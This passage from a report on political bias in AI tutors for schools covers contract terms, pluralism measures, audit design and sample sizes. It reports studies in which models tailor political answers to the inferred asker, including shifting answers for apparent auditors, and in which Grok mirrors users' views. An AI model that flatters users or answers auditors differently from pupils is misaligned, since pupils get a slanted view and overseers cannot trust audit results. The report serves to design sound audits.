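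None of the ten principles requires political balance. The fairness tests check whether products work equally well for different groups of pupils, and the ban on misleading content covers only what the company knows to be materially false or misleading. Everything the sample tutor said about the land reform could comply with the principles.

Some of the privacy terms would still make lock-in less likely. They bar Microsoft from training its models on pupils' conversations, with a narrow exception for safety. This would weaken the feedback loop between models and their users. Pupils can see, erase or switch off what a product remembers about them, which would limit mirroring. But the terms cover only products designed mainly for education, so a pupil who uses a general chatbot for homework may get none of these protections.

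Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for the moratorium, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" that did not address parents' concerns about well-being and learning. The advocacy group Fairplay, by contrast, applauded the unions, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*. Education Week (2026) reports that Randi Weingarten, who signed for the unions, told reporters they would keep fighting for federal and state laws. The published objections are mostly about privacy, safety and whether pupils learn, so a company could satisfy many of its critics without checking its tutor for slant.

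### What schools could require when they buy a tutor

A ministry could license several tutors instead of one, but it would have to negotiate, test and support each one. It would gain little if the models shared a slant, as most did in the Swedish writing tests, or if each family chose the tutor that matched its own views. Variety would help more if the ministry picked suppliers whose tutors gave measurably different answers and had pupils use more than one. Under the court's reasoning about private schools in Norway, offering a choice of tutors would not excuse a slanted default.

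Districts that control content can correct a national slant if they have staff who can do the work. They can also replace it with a local slant, which is a serious risk where nearly everyone already agrees. In Northern Ireland, representatives of four Christian churches wrote the religious education syllabus, which mentioned no other faith before secondary school. Local control of content also does not change the model's training.

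Districts may also lack the power to refuse a product. According to Reason's *Invasion of the Robot Teachers* (2026), New Mexico required all its public schools to use an AI reading tutor called Amira with their youngest pupils. Only after parents and schools objected did the state let districts opt out, and they still needed its approval. Keierleber reports that Google told districts they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features. A contract can reduce this pressure by letting a school stop using one product without losing others.

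Teachers can review a tutor's replies quickly only if they read a sample. If 30 pupils each receive 20 replies in a lesson, reading all 600 at 15 seconds each would take two and a half hours, while reading 30 would take under eight minutes. A sample of that size could reveal a crude slant but probably not a subtle one, and a teacher who shares the slant may not notice it in either case. Teachers can do more by supplying what the tutor left out, as Reinhardt recommends.

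Access to transcripts would help parents find out what lessons contain, which was hard for parents in Norway. But a child who receives 60 replies a week would receive about 2,300 in a 38-week school year, and few parents would read them all. Schools could instead publish the tutor's system prompt, course material and answers to a fixed set of disputed questions, so that parents could judge the tutor without reading a teenager's private questions.

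Privacy rules can make a slant harder to prove. The academy that signed with Microsoft intends to delete its users' conversations at the end of each session unless it has an educational reason to keep them. Under England's standards, products should log conversations. A school could protect pupils and still keep some evidence by storing a small sample without names, though pupils sometimes identify themselves in what they write.

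Suppliers can easily give notice of model changes. Microsoft's contract requires notice of material changes to how its AI operates and lets administrators manage the settings. But the company may not regard a small shift in how a tutor describes a land reform as material, or even know that it has happened. An unauthorised edit, like the one xAI reported in May 2025, would come with no notice. Schools would benefit more from a contractual right to keep the old version for a few weeks while they tested the new one, although this would also delay urgent repairs.

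## How to audit an AI tutor's values

A school that keeps the old version of a tutor while testing the new one needs a test that can detect a slant. An audit is a systematic check of what a tutor says, or of how it affects pupils' beliefs, by someone free to report failures. Before starting, the auditor has to decide what counts as a good answer to a disputed question.

### Three kinds of pluralism

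Suppose 60% of a country's adults think its land reform was fair, 30% think it was unfair, and 10% think the state was right to redistribute the land but wrong to evict the owners. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a language model could reflect such differences.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers, so it would set out all three views. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A steerable model adopts whichever view the user requests, such as the owners'. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does. If 100 pupils asked about the reform, about 60 would hear that it was fair and 30 that it was unfair.

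Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating an opinion poll but works badly in a tutor, because most pupils would hear only the majority's view. Steerable pluralism helps a pupil who has to argue the owners' case in a debate. But *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the term for personalisation to a user's own values, which can lead a tutor to mirror its pupil's views. If a pupil mentions her tenant grandmother and then receives the tenants' case, she may not realise she is getting one side, as she would if she had asked for it. A tutor should therefore take a side only when a pupil explicitly asks it to.

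Overton pluralism, in which a model presents the full range of reasonable answers, is the best default for a tutor. It comes closest to the legal and professional standards of balance used in Germany and England and by the European Court of Human Rights. Its main risk is false balance, which occurs when too many answers are counted as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could state how much support each answer has.

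Auditors can measure Overton pluralism by coverage, the share of the reasonable positions that a reply includes. If there are four reasonable positions, and a reply includes three of them plus one that nobody would defend, its coverage is 75%, and 75% of the positions it includes are valid. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking both percentages, because a model can look more pluralistic by adding unsupported views.

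Researchers can measure steerability by asking people who hold a view whether the model represents it faithfully. They measure distributional pluralism by comparing the model's mix of answers with the population's, often using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two match. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) measured both coverage and divergence in AI-written reviews. The best model covered 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised, but every model covered considerably fewer of their perspectives. A tutor could likewise mention the evictions without explaining how the evicted families saw them.

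An AI tutor's answer can sound neutral and still fail to cover most of the disagreement on a topic. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research in which coverage had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality.

### Choosing the questions and the positions

The questions should come from the pupils' own syllabus. An audit might use 40 disputed questions, including requests for help with an essay or a reading passage. It should also include some settled questions, such as whether the evictions happened, which the tutor should answer the same way for every pupil. Auditors should keep some questions secret so that nobody can train the tutor to pass.

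Concrete questions are better than abstract ones. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*. Their answers to general values questionnaires only weakly predicted what they would prioritize in a specific situation. Similarly, a tutor's answer to an abstract question about equality may reveal little about how it would describe a particular eviction.

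A politically mixed panel then lists the positions that a fair answer to each question must include. For the land reform, the panel should include historians and members of tenants' and owners' families. Simulating the panel with language models would be cheaper, but Yao and colleagues found that simulated respondents were less varied than real ones and reflected some subgroups more than others. A randomly selected panel of 20 would miss a view held by 5% of the population about 36% of the time, so organisers should deliberately recruit people with minority views.

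The panel members will disagree about which positions are reasonable. The auditors could include any position that at least a tenth of the public holds or that recognised historians defend, unless it depends on a factual claim that the evidence refutes. That threshold is a political choice, so the auditors should publish it along with the panel's objections.

### Why audits can mislead

An AI tutor may answer an auditor differently from how it answers a pupil. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel gave three political questionnaires to six leading models in April 2026, changing only how the asker described themselves. They collected 30,990 answers. The table shows results for 500 survey questions on which Republicans and Democrats differ most.

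| What the asker revealed | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77%, depending on the model |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

The shift towards the conservative asker was about eight times as large as the shift towards the progressive one, measured by the distance between the models' answers and those of each party's supporters. The models seem to have treated the asker as left-leaning by default. When Törnberg and Schimmel had them describe the likely asker, 94% of replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. In another test, the models picked the Democratic answer as the one an unidentified asker wanted 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a declared progressive and 19% for a declared conservative.

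A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. The models may also have treated "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" partly as an instruction to give a conservative answer, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift. Whatever the cause, a score from one questionnaire is a poor guide to what a child from a conservative family would hear.

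When the asker claimed to be a student doing civics homework, the answers were almost the same as when the asker revealed nothing. This suggests that an ordinary audit may predict fairly well what a pupil who gives no political clues will hear. But the test used only 30 questions, all about American politics.

Auditors can reduce the problem by using ordinary pupil accounts and asking questions in the middle of normal homework, without multiple-choice options. They should also vary who seems to be asking, and report both the default answer and how much it changes with the asker. They should balance the wording of questions too. In the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire, 36 of the 62 statements lean right and 20 lean left, so a model that tends to agree with everything will look more right-wing than it is.

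### Running and scoring the conversations

Auditors should test the product that pupils use, with the school's system prompt, course material and memory settings. They could use five pupil profiles: one who reveals nothing, a tenant's grandchild, an owner's grandchild, and two who say nothing about their families but use loaded words such as "land theft" or "land justice". They should test each profile in every language that pupils speak at school. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English.

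Because a pupil's views emerge gradually, auditors could build up to each question over several messages, as Timoneda did. They could then ask about an unrelated dispute, because a tutor may generalise from one opinion to another. For example, Grok's answers on gun control shifted with what the user had said about abortion, even though the user had not mentioned guns.

*EduFair-Bench* (2026), which tests whether tutors treat different groups fairly, used a language model as its student, partly to avoid exposing real children to a tutor that might treat them badly. But it warns that simulated students make different mistakes from real ones, and differ in how long they persist and when they seek help. Auditors could check whether simulated conversations are realistic by comparing them with a sample of real conversations with names removed.

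The audit then needs at least three scores for each topic:

- Coverage is the share of the panel's positions that the tutor presents well enough for people who hold them to recognise.
- Lean is how much better the tutor treats one side than the other.
- Shift is how far the lean moves between pupil profiles.

Suppose the tutor favours the tenants in 55% of its replies to pupils who reveal nothing about themselves, 75% to tenants' grandchildren and 35% to owners' grandchildren. If the target is an even split, the tutor's lean with the first group is only 5 points, but its shift between the other two is 40. Auditors should therefore report lean and shift as separate scores. They should also count refusals separately instead of treating them as moderate answers.

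Because an audit may produce thousands of replies, language models will have to do most of the scoring. They compare texts more reliably than they score them individually. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, had several models rate how strongly texts supported or opposed a value. The ratings switched between support and opposition 48% of the time, compared with 29% when the models ranked texts against one another.

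The judge could therefore score lean by comparing the tutor's best case for the tenants with its best case for the owners. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) has a suitable scale, from 0 for equal treatment to 2 for clear bias, with a note of which side benefits. Its judge must consider what each reply leaves out as well as what it includes. *SafeTutors* requires its judge to quote the exact reply in which a tutor fails, which would let a person check the verdict quickly.

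People still need to check a sample of the AI judges' scores. Timoneda's two AI judges agreed in 93.9% of cases, but when a person scored some of the same answers, only 78% of the scores were within one point of the judges' on the 0–10 scale. AI judges may be least reliable on views that are rare in their training text, and those are the views a tutor is most likely to leave out.

Auditors should repeat the whole audit after every model update and save each reply with its date, model version and system prompt. Nobody can query the older version of Grok that Timoneda studied any more, so he could compare it with a newer one only because the conversations with it had survived.

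### Developers' own tests

Some developers publish tests of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each question has five versions, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. They were close to objective on mildly worded prompts but moderately biased on emotionally charged ones, especially those with a liberal slant.

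OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show any sign of political bias. That figure covers replies on all subjects, including recipes and computer code. If one reply in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1% of those could be biased. The share of biased replies could be higher still in a history course full of disputed questions.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair requested the same kind of help but were written from opposing political viewpoints, and a Claude model judged whether the two replies were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89%, and Llama 4 66%. These models are now old, but Anthropic still tests for political bias, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 adds longer conversations about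 elections.

A high score for even-handedness does not rule out mirroring. A model can score well by writing an equally strong one-sided essay for each side, but each pupil would read only one. Anthropic separately measured how often replies acknowledged opposing views, and the highest figure was 46%.

Both companies' tests also used single prompts instead of conversations and focused on American politics. Both relied mainly on one of the company's own models as the grader, although Anthropic also tried others. Anthropic's main grader agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time. Graders that agree can still miss the same biases, and these models did not always apply the same standard. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of replies as even-handed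 when one only said that the issue was complex.

More fundamentally, these tests cover only the developer's product, not a tutor built on it. Anthropic notes that companies using Claude through its programming interface can configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. A ministry therefore cannot rely on a developer's score. But Anthropic has published its test prompts and grading instructions, so a ministry could adapt them to its own syllabus.

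### How many replies and pupils an audit needs

Sample sizes depend on how small a difference the auditor wants to detect. The usual standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, and 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. To compare two groups of replies, the formula is:

replies per group = 7.85 × 2 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

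Here p is the share of replies that favour one side, d is the difference to detect, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. Detecting a 5-percentage-point difference when p is near 50% takes 7.85 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,570 replies per group. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 390 per group.

The formula assumes independent replies. Replies in the same conversation resemble one another, so it is safest to count each conversation once. Forty questions in two languages, repeated 20 times, would give 1,600 conversations per pupil profile, or 8,000 for five profiles. Timoneda's study had a similar total of 7,500, with 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and user. Comparing two groups of 50 can reliably detect only differences of about 28 points or more, which is enough to find strong mirroring but not a slight lean.

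The results would hold only for those 40 questions, and asking the same questions more times would not make them more representative of the syllabus. If the auditors test each question separately at a 5% significance level, they should expect about two false alarms. They can ask the flagged questions again before accusing anyone.

Between full audits, a school could ask the tutor 100 questions every day. This could detect a shift of about 14 points from a well-measured baseline, which should be enough to catch a crude unauthorised edit to the system prompt.

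Studies of pupils' beliefs need larger samples. To detect a change of 0.1 SD, the formula again gives about 1,570 pupils per group (7.85 × 2 ÷ 0.1²). But pupils in the same class share a teacher and influence one another. The intra-class correlation measures how much more alike classmates are than pupils from different classes. If it is 0.05 and classes have 25 pupils, the sample must be 2.2 times as large (1 + 24 × 0.05), so each group needs about 3,450 pupils in about 138 classes.

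| Change in pupils' attitudes | Pupils per group if independent | Pupils per group in classes of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 SD, as in the Haryana classes | 480 | 1,070 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 3,450 |
| 0.034 SD, as with eight weeks of hidden arguments | 13,600 | 29,900 |

If a third of the pupils dropped out before the last survey, the study of a 0.1 SD change would need to start with about 5,200 pupils per group. A national programme could supply enough pupils for any of these studies, but a single district could usually detect only large effects.

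### Separating what the tutor says from what pupils believe

Researchers need to audit a tutor's replies and also study its pupils. An audit can find a slant within days, but it cannot show whether the slant persuaded any pupils, and it might miss the influence of a tutor whose replies are balanced but whose choice of topics sways pupils. Studying pupils can show whether their beliefs changed, though not which replies changed them.

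| | Audit of replies | Study of pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Who could run it | Developers, ministries, universities or journalists | Universities or a national statistics office, with the ministry's help |
| Access needed | Pupil accounts, version numbers, the system prompt and permission to publish | Schools that start at different times, chosen by lot, with repeated surveys and records of use |
| Privacy protection | Little needed if the pupils are invented | Consent, coded records and secure storage outside the school |
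| Time | Days or weeks | Years |
| What it would miss | Whether pupils ask these questions, and whether they believe the answers | Which replies mattered, and changes too small for the sample |

Developers can test a model before release, but they have a commercial reason to report good results and may not know what instructions a school will add. A ministry has those instructions but may have written a bias into them. Outside researchers are more independent, though an operator could close their accounts unless a contract or law protects them. Teachers know which questions pupils ask and which local views a national panel might overlook. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), teachers in Hawai‘i sketched tools for checking an AI system for problems such as stereotyping before using it in class.

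Some facts, such as how often disputed topics come up, are available only from real pupils' conversations, but researchers may not need to read those conversations. The operator could run the auditors' scoring program on its own records and release only totals for large groups, while an independent inspector checked that the operator had used the right program and all the records.

A survey of pupils' political opinions is more sensitive than an audit of the tutor's replies, since a government could misuse the survey results. The research team should keep names separate from answers and never give individual results to schools or ministries. Pupils also need to trust that the team will do this, or they may give whatever answers seem safe.

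The study should measure the spread of answers as well as the average, to detect homogenisation, and survey the same pupils repeatedly, to detect entrenchment. In the hypothetical town, where the share who changed their minds fell from 30% to 10%, about 60 people per group would be enough to detect the fall, or about 130 per group if they were in classes of 25. Following them until they are 25 will be difficult, and by then the school will have replaced the tutor many times. Researchers should therefore save the replies of every version those pupils use, so they can later connect a change in beliefs to what the tutor said.
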